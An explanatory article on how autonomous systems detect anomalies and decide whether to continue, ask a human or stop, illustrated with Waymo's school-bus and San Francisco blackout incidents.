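# How autonomous systems detect abnormal behaviour, and when they should intervene, ask for help or stop

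## Normal behaviour, anomalies, false alarms and the possible responses

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a driverless taxi, a factory robot arm or a software agent that places orders. Anomaly detection means comparing what the system does, or what its sensors pick up, with a model of expected behaviour, and raising an alarm when the two differ. After an alarm, the system can carry on, intervene, ask a human for help or stop.

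*Anomaly Detection Methods in Autonomous Robotic Missions* (Chirayil Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) found about five times as many papers on anomaly detection in robots from 2022 as from 2015. It also found that researchers disagreed about what an anomaly is and how it differs from a fault.

A system's model of expected behaviour can come from a documented norm, set out in a law, manual or procedure, or from an observed norm, which the system infers from what people or machines usually do. These norms can conflict, and conduct that satisfies both may still be wrong.

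### Four meanings of "normal"

Behaviour can be normal because a rule prescribes it, because it usually happens, because it leads to success at the task, or because an informed judge would find it reasonable.

Suppose a robot carries linen along a hospital corridor, and its written procedure requires it to keep right and never wait in front of a fire door. At noon, when the corridor fills up, the porters leave their trolleys in front of the fire door, and the robot, which learned where to wait from them, waits there too. This is usual and the linen arrives on time, but it breaks the procedure and a fire officer would object. The next day, the robot passes on the left to avoid water spilled on the right. It has never done this before and it breaks the procedure, but the linen arrives dry and almost anyone would approve. On the third day, the robot keeps right, at its usual pace and on schedule,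 past a patient who has fallen to the floor. A detector based on the procedure, past routes or delivery times would not raise an alarm, because only someone who knows what a fallen patient means would call the robot's conduct abnormal.

Computer security has long distinguished unusual behaviour from forbidden behaviour. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses "anomaly detection" for flagging whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, and "policy detection" for flagging what someone has decided in advance to forbid. It is harder to monitor whether behaviour succeeds, because the outcome is often known too late to act on. Judging whether behaviour is reasonable requires a person, or a model good enough to replace one.

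Each of these standards also depends on conditions that may go unchecked. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) describes normal behaviour as a function F that is valid only under a set of assumptions A, and reports that robotic detectors of the time monitored departures from F but not changes in A. In its example, a robot built for flat floors is on a slope. The robot's movements may look odd because the ground has changed, and monitoring for that change directly can be more effective.

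### Anomaly, fault and failure

An anomaly is an observation that departs from a model of expected behaviour. A fault is a defect in the system itself, such as a stuck sensor, a worn joint or a programming error. A failure occurs when the system does harm or does not do its job. A fault may cause an anomaly and then a failure, but each can also occur without the others.

Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues describe a robot that learned to plan its own movements by trial and error. After something in its surroundings changes, the robot takes a route nobody has seen it take and still reaches its goal in about the usual time, so the route is an anomaly but not a failure. Gupta and colleagues point out more generally that a robot can behave anomalously often without ever failing. This is because a model of normal behaviour records only some of the ways a task can go well, and an open environment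 has many more. People, weather, light and furniture keep combining in new ways, most of them harmless.

A working sensor can also give useless data. Gupta and colleagues imagine a passing car that splashes water over a lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light. For a few seconds the lidar correctly measures the water, but the mapping software should ignore those readings. Gupta and colleagues recommend filtering out such data without raising an alarm about the robot's behaviour.

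Engineers usually build a robot to tolerate somewhat more than its normal load or speed, so a reading just outside the normal range need not mean trouble. Similarly, a car engine can run at its redline for a moment, but holding it there can damage it. Gupta and colleagues therefore suggest basing emergency stops on how risky a state is and how long or how often the robot is in it. They acknowledge that nobody has tested most of the possible states, so designers have to infer much of the risk.

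### A score and a threshold

Most detectors give each observation an anomaly score, which measures how far the observation is from the detector's model of normal behaviour. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The simplest anomaly score is the distance of a reading from its average, but it misses readings that are normal individually and wrong in combination. *Online data-driven anomaly detection in autonomous robots* (Khalastchi, Kalech and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three types of anomaly, using a drone as the example. An airspeed higher than the drone can physically reach is a point anomaly, because it is impossible in any situation. An airspeed of zero is normal on the ground but a contextual anomaly in flight. If the altimeter shows the same plausible height throughout a climb, the readings form a collective anomaly, because the height should be changing.

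The Mahalanobis distance, a measure from classical statistics, can catch all three, given suitable data. It takes several sensors at once and accounts for how they usually vary together. If x is the list of current readings, μ the list of their normal averages and C the covariance matrix (a table of how much each sensor varies and how closely each pair moves together), the distance is

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)].

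With a single sensor, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. With two, it also depends on how their readings vary together. Suppose a drone measures its height with an altimeter and with GPS. In normal flight, each reading varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the two have a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. If both show 20 metres above average because the drone has climbed a little, D is about 2.1. If the altimeter shows 20 metres above average and GPS 20 metres below, D is about 8.9. Each reading is as far from its average as before, but this combination hardly ever occurs in normal flight.

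These figures are invented, but Khalastchi and colleagues tested nearly the same case in a flight simulator. They froze the altimeter while the aircraft kept climbing. The distance was 0.8 before the fault, rose as high as 23.47 as the GPS and altimeter heights diverged, and fell back to 0.81 once the altimeter worked again.

Someone must still choose the threshold. Khalastchi and colleagues compared each reading with a moving window of recent ones, and set the threshold at the largest distance found within that window. This lets the detector adapt as the flight changes. But readings that set off an alarm enter the window too, so a fault that lasts long enough becomes part of what counts as normal.

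In *Detecting Anomalies in Unmanned Vehicles Using the Mahalanobis Distance*, an earlier paper from the same group, Lin, Khalastchi and Kaminka ran the detector over a normal journey and chose a threshold that left at least 93% of the distances below it. The threshold was 15 for a commercial drone and 0.081 for a vacuum-cleaning robot, so a threshold chosen for one machine may not suit another. When one of the drone's sensors dropped rapidly to zero, the distance exceeded the threshold in 59 of the fault's 64 time steps.

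Their detector, however, raised no alarm when a sensor froze at a legitimate value. When they fed it the changes between successive readings instead of the readings, it detected the frozen sensor, but only at the end of the fault. Khalastchi and colleagues cite a survey of faults in robot football teams in which every type of fault appeared as an anomaly in the monitored data. The frozen sensor is a counterexample, at least for a detector that uses only the values. A frozen sensor stands out if another reading that it should match is changing, as the GPS height was in the simulator.

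The choice of sensors mattered even more. Lin and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 0.71%, 0.17% and 0.10% on three flights with two correlated sensors, and 2.06%, 34.29% and 60.17% on the same flights with unrelated sensors. Four correlated sensors gave more false alarms than two on every flight, with a rate of nearly 22% on one of them. The detector also flagged take-off and landing, although nothing was wrong with the aircraft, because its model of normal behaviour came from level flight. This is the kind of change in assumptions that Gupta and his co-authors later described.

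### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 0.17% amounts to about one false alarm a minute for the drone, which sent its readings ten times a second. How likely an alarm is to be real depends on the base rate, which is how often real problems occur among all the moments checked.

Suppose one in every 10,000 checks has a real fault. The detector's recall, the share of real faults that raise an alarm, is 99%, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In a million checks, it catches 99 of the 100 faults and raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 checks. The precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore 99 out of 10,098, or just under 1%.

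Axelsson does the same calculation for a medical test and says that the answer surprised him too. The usual mistake is to read "99% accurate" as "99% likely to be right when it goes off". The term "false-alarm rate" adds to the confusion because it means the share of clean checks that raise an alarm, but sounds like the share of alarms that are false. In this example, the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%, yet 99% of its alarms are false.

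Such a detector is still very useful when it raises no alarm, because only one of the roughly 990,000 checks without an alarm misses a real fault.

Improving the recall does little to improve the precision, because clean checks so heavily outnumber the rest. Axelsson considered a computer network that writes a million log entries a day, with two break-ins that leave traces in ten entries each. If the detector catches every trace and raises a false alarm on one clean entry in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. Lowering the recall to 70% only reduces that share to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 instead reduces it to about 2%, and he thought nobody would bother to respond to alarms at that level. His base rates were assumptions, as he admits, but the result does not depend on their exact values. In the robot example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from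 one in 100 to about one in 10,000 before half the alarms were real.

A second check can filter out some false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined every alarm and made independent mistakes, about half of the alarms that passed both would be real. But independence is hard to get. Two readings taken a tenth of a second apart by the same wet lidar provide little more evidence than one.

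### Setting the threshold from past scores

Conformal calibration uses past scores to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on similar new cases below a chosen level. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a version for detecting outliers. The designer collects N scores from clean cases that were not used to train the model and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N+1)(1−α) rounded up to a whole number. Any new case with a higher score raises an alarm.

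Suppose a robot arm has completed nine clean runs, with scores of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1 and 3.0, and its operator accepts false alarms on 20% of clean runs. Since (9+1)(1−0.2) = 8, the alarm threshold is the eighth smallest score, 2.1. A new run that scores 1.9 passes, and one that scores 2.6 raises an alarm.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof. If the tenth run is of the same sort as the first nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the eighth smallest of the old scores only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a two in ten chance. The proof requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model that produced the scores.

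It does need enough data. With nine scores, a false-alarm target of 5% requires the tenth smallest score, which does not exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and the alarm never sounds. A target of one false alarm in 10,000, at which half the alarms in the earlier example would be real, requires at least 9,999 clean scores, more than most robot laboratories have.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed anomalies. A detector that gave each run a random score would satisfy it and be useless. The guarantee also holds only on average, and Angelopoulos and Bates point out that all the errors can fall in one group of cases. A drone could meet its target false-alarm rate over whole flights and still raise a false alarm at every landing. Their remedy is to calibrate each group separately. For the drone, this would mean separate thresholds for take-off, level flight and landing, each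 set from clean scores for that phase.

The conformal guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones. The技术 assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that old and new cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a camera system calibrated in the morning and used in the afternoon, when the light is different and more people are eating lunch. If the engineers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can give more weight to the old scores that resemble the new conditions. If conditions drift slowly, they can favour recent scores, but the loss of protection depends on the size of the drift, which nobody knows exactly beforehand. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of when robots should carry out spoken or written instructions, states that the conformal guarantee does not hold after a change of domain.

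This is a problem for robots, because they most need a detector in new surroundings. An alarm shows only that a case looks different from the calibration cases, and either a broken gripper or a new tablecloth can cause that difference.

### Continuing, asking or stopping

Once the alarm has sounded, the best response depends on the probability of a real problem and on what each mistake would cost. Let p be that probability. Let M be the cost of carrying on when the problem is real, S the cost of stopping when nothing is wrong, and A the cost of putting a question to a human. The human gives the wrong answer with probability e. The expected costs are then:

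- continuing: pM
- stopping: (1−p)S
- asking: A + e(pM + (1−p)S)

The formula for asking always includes the loss from asking the question, but includes the loss from a mistake only when the answer is wrong. People can answer wrongly, as a remote assistant did when asked about a school bus in Austin. The losses below use invented values of M = 1000, S = 10, A = 1 and e = 0.05.

| Probability of a real problem | Continue | Ask | Stop |
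|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 9.995 |
| 0.01 | 10.00 | 1.995 | 9.90 |
| 0.5 | 500.00 | 26.25 | 5.00 |

Continuing has the lowest expected loss at the lowest probability, asking at 0.01 and stopping at 0.5. The best response changes from continuing to asking at about 0.0016, and from asking to stopping at about 0.14. In the base-rate example, one alarm in 100 is real, which is well inside the range for asking. An alarm that is nearly always false can therefore still be worth acting on, if the action is a question that causes little loss. Shutting the robot down each time would have about five times the expected loss of asking.

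The range in which the robot should ask a human for help shrinks as the human's answers become less accurate. If the human is wrong one time in five, the range is only about 0.004 to 0.034, and above it the robot should stop without asking.

Horvitz derived this structure in 1999, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, for an e-mail assistant that could open the user's calendar, ask whether the user wanted it open, or do nothing. Two probability thresholds separated the three choices. They shifted with circumstances, because an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work. Derner applies similar reasoning to a robot that must execute an instruction, question it or refuse it. He assigns a penalty of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty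 of 2, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, these penalties imply that the robot should execute it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, refuse when that probability is below 2/5, and ask in between.

All this assumes that the probability is meaningful. Derner estimated it by asking a language model the same question ten times and counting the votes. The votes were often unanimous, so they could not separate more certain cases from less certain ones, and the robot never carried out a clear instruction with two of the six model set-ups. Combining the votes with graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed this in his tests.

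The wrong intervention can make things worse, so the penalties for intervening should be counted separately. One such intervention is switching to a fallback, a prepared safe action that replaces the current plan. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) considers a simulated robot arm that has already failed and must either apply the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a person first. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and asking adds 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If they are right 80% of the time, the averages are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The two options have equal average penalties when about 59% of its diagnoses are right.

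The vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested, which answer questions about images, did not change how often they asked for help when the price of a question changed fourfold. The models also had to name the cause of a failure from camera images. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type examined, they refused 78% to 100% of the time when "cannot be determined" was the last option in the list, but only 0% to 6% of the time when it was the first. A script played the person in these experiments, so they provide little evidence about how people would answer. They are good evidence against using a model's stated confidence to decide when to ask, and Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and explicit costs.

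The three-line model leaves out a good deal, including delay. At a probability of 0.01, asking remains the best choice only if the loss from waiting is less than about 8. A moving machine also has to do something while it waits. A car, for example, must either keep moving, which in effect means continuing, or halt in its lane, which means stopping.

The model also assigns no harm to stopping when the problem is real. A road vehicle that cannot continue tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state such as being parked at the kerb. The risk in that state is lower than the risk of driving on, but it may still be high. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station creates a new problem, and a drone cannot safely stop its motors in mid-air. If stopping could injure someone, the calculation should include that harm, which may exceed the harm of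 continuing slowly to a better place to stop.

Finally, the model includes only one machine and a human with nothing else to do. A thousand robots that each make one check a minute, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would send about ten questions a minute, nearly all of them false alarms. Whether a question is worth asking then depends on who else is waiting. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) analyse several software agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks a piece of information, and can search for it, ask for it, or work on other parts of its task. They prove that no rule applied to each agent separately can be optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on all the others in the queue. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can work while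 it waits, and an agent that finds the answer itself can withdraw its question.

Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay the other. On 864 synthetic cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. These cases had only three or four tasks each, and Wang and colleagues assume that the human's answers are always correct, which is unlikely when a busy person faces a long queue of mostly false alarms.

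## Robotaxis that asked a human for help in Austin and San Francisco

Slow and wrong answers from human helpers have both caused trouble for driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city, and so many taxis asked for help at once that the helpers fell behind. In Austin, Texas, three weeks later, a taxi stopped for a school bus, asked whether the bus's signals were on, received the wrong answer and drove past.

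### How the cars ask for help

Remote assistance is advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle without driving it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it, and nearly all stressed that their staff only advise. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the job at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to that of a dispatcher who advises human drivers. Tesla's staff can also drive a stranded car themselves, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

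Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the company's system in its letter to Markey. The car always starts the exchange, sending a specific request when its software detects an ambiguous situation. An agent trained for that type of request then responds, perhaps by checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty or by suggesting a path around an obstacle. Meanwhile, the software keeps driving and working on the problem, and it can use or reject the agent's answer. McNamara gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. After responding, the agent returns to a common pool to wait for a request from another car, and nobody watches a particular car throughout its trip.

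A car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed, because Waymo regards a second opinion as extra protection. McNamara says the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), a public summary of the letter. Half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median time for a signal to travel one way between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. These figures don't include the time the agent takes to look at the scene and respond. McNamara says only that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

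Emergencies can take longer. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a case in Austin in which an ambulance had to find another route. A police officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, and the police said it had no serious consequences.

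The most useful figure would be how often the cars request help, but all seven companies refused to give it to Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. McNamara called Waymo's rate a trade secret and argued that the raw number would mean little because the cars resolve most requests on their own.

Waymo's published figures give only a loose upper limit on how many human answers its taxis receive per trip. Its 400,000 trips a week come to about 40 a minute. If each answer took half a minute of an agent's time, which is a guess, 70 agents could give 140 answers a minute, or three and a half per trip. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Waymo is closer to needing a human answer on every trip or on one trip in a thousand, which would mean far less dependence on people.

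Markey's office paid more attention to latency. It found average one-way delays of between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds across the companies, and cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledged that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. When a car has already stopped, getting the right answer matters much more than getting it a quarter of a second sooner.

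### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The fullest account of the Austin incident is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo was approaching from the opposite direction on the street, which has two through lanes each way and no divider. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

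The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before it got an answer, a fourth vehicle passed in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

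Texas law requires a driver approaching a stopped school bus with its signals on to stop and stay stopped, but traffic on East Oltorf Street that morning was driving past. A detector that based its definition of normal on that traffic would have given its highest anomaly score to the Waymo while it was briefly stopped, even though it was then the vehicle obeying the law.

This is a good reason to take traffic rules from the law rather than from other drivers. But what other drivers do is also evidence about the situation on the road. If several in a row pass a bus, its signals may be off, and a driver who could not see the lights well might reasonably conclude that they are. Investigators have not said whether Waymo's software or the agent inferred this. The preliminary account also does not explain why the software was uncertain about a bus with flashing lights in clear weather, or what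 the agent could see.

The wording of the question may have made the error more likely. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the agent would have answered "No" after either mistaking the bus for a city bus or overlooking the lights. Two separate questions would have shown which fact the agent had wrong, and might have prompted the agent to look again.

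Waymo's main protection against bad advice is the car's ability to reject it. This works well when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car's sensors pick up the cyclist. In Austin, the car was unsure of the fact it asked about, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurances that its vehicles ignore dangerous advice. That is a fair conclusion for questions of fact like this one, but the incident is much weaker evidence about advice that would send a car into something its sensors can detect.

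Markey's office also asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to explain the agent's answer. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo requires its agents to keep a valid licence. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a delay of 150 milliseconds cannot explain the answer.

The car probably should not have asked for help, or at least should not have acted on a single answer. A car already stopped at a school bus loses very little by waiting until the bus leaves, while a wrong decision to go could kill a child. Waymo could have required a second agent to agree before the car moved. Two people watching the same unclear video might make the same mistake, but the second opinion would have taken only a few more seconds.

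The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety and can order recalls, was already asking about remote assistance nearly six weeks before the incident. On 3 December 2025, it sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In the first item, it asked what part remote assistance played around stopped school buses, and what criteria the software or a remote agent could use to decide that a car could pass one.

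### The safety recall that did not end the problem

By then, Waymo had recalled its whole fleet because a different fault had caused cars to pass school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as city buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

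Both rules were sensible, and the cars had followed both for some time without this result, until the change in prediction brought the rules into conflict. The car was then comparing its behaviour with the wrong expectation, because the driver of a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to move.

The first case Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo pulled out of a side street and drove round the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off, and then down its other side. That incident reached the news, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

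Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while examining an increase in how often the cars passed buses with their stop arms out. No car had detected that its own behaviour was abnormal, and the anomaly could show up only in the fleet's overall rate, after enough cars had already broken the law. Waymo approved a fix on 30 October and installed it on every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

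The Austin school district installed cameras on the stop arms of all its buses in 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. In a letter of 20 November, the district listed 19 times Waymo vehicles had illegally passed its buses and asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. Carrier Management (2025) reported that five of these violations occurred that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In one case, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

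FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* quotes Waymo as saying that its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". This does not necessarily contradict the district, because a student can be in the road but outside the car's path. But the law requires drivers to wait even when the path is clear, and another child may be about to step out from behind the bus.

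The recall may not have covered every cause. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. The other seven may not have led to citations, or something else may have caused them. The January incident on East Oltorf Street is harder to attribute to the original fault, because Waymo's explanation of that fault does not involve remote assistance, and the car moved only after a person had told it that the signals were off.

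Violations continued after the fix. The Austin count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB mentions another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. It later added one from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

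On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a new one, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The problem therefore persisted, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, whereas NHTSA could collect later incidents over a much longer period, from a fleet under close scrutiny. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after the fix, which NHTSA asked for in its December request.

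Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to have recorded the offence. The claim is therefore better evidence for Austin, where every bus has a camera, than for cities that rely on passers-by with phones.

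The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. It will try to determine the probable cause of the Austin incidents and will recommend changes, but cannot enforce them. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which would mean 2027 or January 2028. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, also on 23 January, causing minor injuries.

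### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency managers advised people to stay at home.

Waymo's cars already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and the drivers take turns. They also occasionally asked a person to confirm that this was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. With so many signals out at once, the requests for confirmation surged and a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested, which made the congestion worse.

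Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes cars that appeared to have stopped in junctions and live traffic lanes, some of them blocking other Waymos. Waymo did not say how many cars stalled, how many requests they sent or how long they waited. Without those numbers, it is hard to judge from the 7,000 successful crossings how often the system failed.

As the blackout continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross junctions without working traffic lights "more decisively".

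A blackout changes what counts as an anomaly. A single dark traffic light is usually rare enough that a car might reasonably check whether it has misread the scene, but during a blackout the car should expect dark lights. Gupta and colleagues wanted robots to monitor for changed assumptions like those caused by a power cut.

The new information has a limit, because a police officer directing traffic overrides the four-way-stop rule, and officers were directing traffic in San Francisco. A car that asks for human help less often has to recognise the officer by itself, which has proved difficult. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in late November 2026, partly because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

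### Why a shared anomaly overwhelms the people answering

In a hypothetical blackout, cars send 15 requests a minute to ten agents, who can each answer one a minute. The queue grows by five cars a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait 15 minutes, because the agents clear only 10 requests a minute.

More generally, if λ requests arrive each minute and the agents can answer only μ, where λ > μ, then after t minutes the queue holds (λ − μ)t cars, and a car that joins then waits (λ − μ)t/μ minutes. Here the wait grows by half a minute for every minute of overload. The agents are working at full speed throughout and may be answering every question correctly.

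Extra staff help much more at the start than later. Five more agents in the first minute would prevent a queue. If they arrived after half an hour, 150 cars would already be waiting, and the extra agents would only stop the queue from growing. Clearing it in the next 15 minutes, with requests still arriving at the same rate, would take 25 agents in total. If the power came back and requests fell to five a minute, the original ten agents would still need another half hour to catch up.

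On any other day, ten agents could seem like plenty. If the fleet has 1,000 cars and each sends a request every 200 minutes on average, the agents receive five requests a minute, half of what they can handle. If the cars run into trouble independently, 15 or more requests would arrive in the same minute only about once in three days, and the agents would clear the excess almost immediately. Requests would practically never continue at that rate for half an hour by chance.

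Requests for help are not independent during a blackout, because a single cause leaves hundreds of cars needing help at the same moment and for hours afterwards. Blackouts are rare, so they barely change the long-run average number of requests. A company that hires for average demand can therefore have enough staff almost every day but too few during a blackout, when people across the city need its cars out of the way.

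McNamara explains in the letter that Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, and from forecasts of trips and mileage. These can predict a busy Friday evening, but they are much less useful for predicting a fire at an electricity substation, a flood or a citywide mobile network failure. McNamara adds that Waymo can move work between its centres and bring in more agents, but the queue grows while those agents are on their way.

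Agents should have fewer requests to answer because the cars can settle some questions themselves. In the example, if a third of the cars did so and withdrew their requests before an agent reached them, only ten requests a minute would need an answer and the queue would not grow. Waymo says that its cars normally settle far more than a third. The backlog in San Francisco therefore suggests that either requests surged enormously or the cars were much worse than usual at resolving this type of question. Waymo has not published enough information to tell which.

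Stalled cars can also create more requests, because a Waymo waiting in a junction is an obstacle for the Waymo behind it, which may then ask for help too. Smith points out that some cars may have to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if the company treats each car separately. A human agent who takes requests strictly in order could spend a minute answering a car that has no room to move. Wang and colleagues' result for software agents that share one human also applies here.

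Companies can limit the damage without hiring enough assistants for the worst day. Zoox, another robotaxi company, tracks how busy its assistants are and makes fewer taxis available when the assistants are overloaded, according to its letter to Markey. This reduces the number of new requests. Waymo did something similar, though late, when it suspended its service. Companies can also use one answer for many cars. If a supervisor confirms that the power is out in a district, every car there can use that answer, so 150 requests become one. Waymo's information about regional power cuts works in roughly this way.

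A car also needs something safe to do when no answer comes. Interiano writes that an Aurora truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responded to its request. McNamara describes a similar fallback for a lost connection. In San Francisco, however, the connection appears to have worked but the answers came late, and a late answer may not trigger the same fallback. A company can avoid this gap by giving every request a time limit, after which the car acts as if the connection had failed.

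On the scale engineers use to grade driving automation, a level 4 vehicle must handle every situation within its permitted area without a human, if necessary by reaching a minimal risk condition, while a level 3 system may rely on a human to take over. Before the blackout, Smith had argued that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not pause, is arguably only level 3. The cars that stood in traffic waiting for confirmation during the blackout do not fit Waymo's description of remote assistance as a supplement to a car that can drive without it.

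### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its operations, and that they had worked well during smaller power cuts. That is a reasonable defence of the original decision, because with a few dozen cars an unnecessary request takes up a few seconds of someone's time, while a mistake at a dark junction could injure people. As the fleet grew, each request delayed more cars waiting behind it in the queue, but Waymo kept the same rule.

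The company also points to its overall record. According to McNamara, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death in their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas. If the figure is even roughly right, taking the cars off the road would probably lead to more injuries. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The five who did so on East Oltorf Street show that human drivers can be a low standard for comparison.

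But a crash rate leaves out most of what went wrong in these cases. None of the school-bus violations that led to the recall caused a collision, so the rate excludes them. Driving near school buses also makes up a tiny share of the miles, and a good average can hide poor performance in one small group of situations. Angelopoulos and Bates gave the same warning about conformal calibration.

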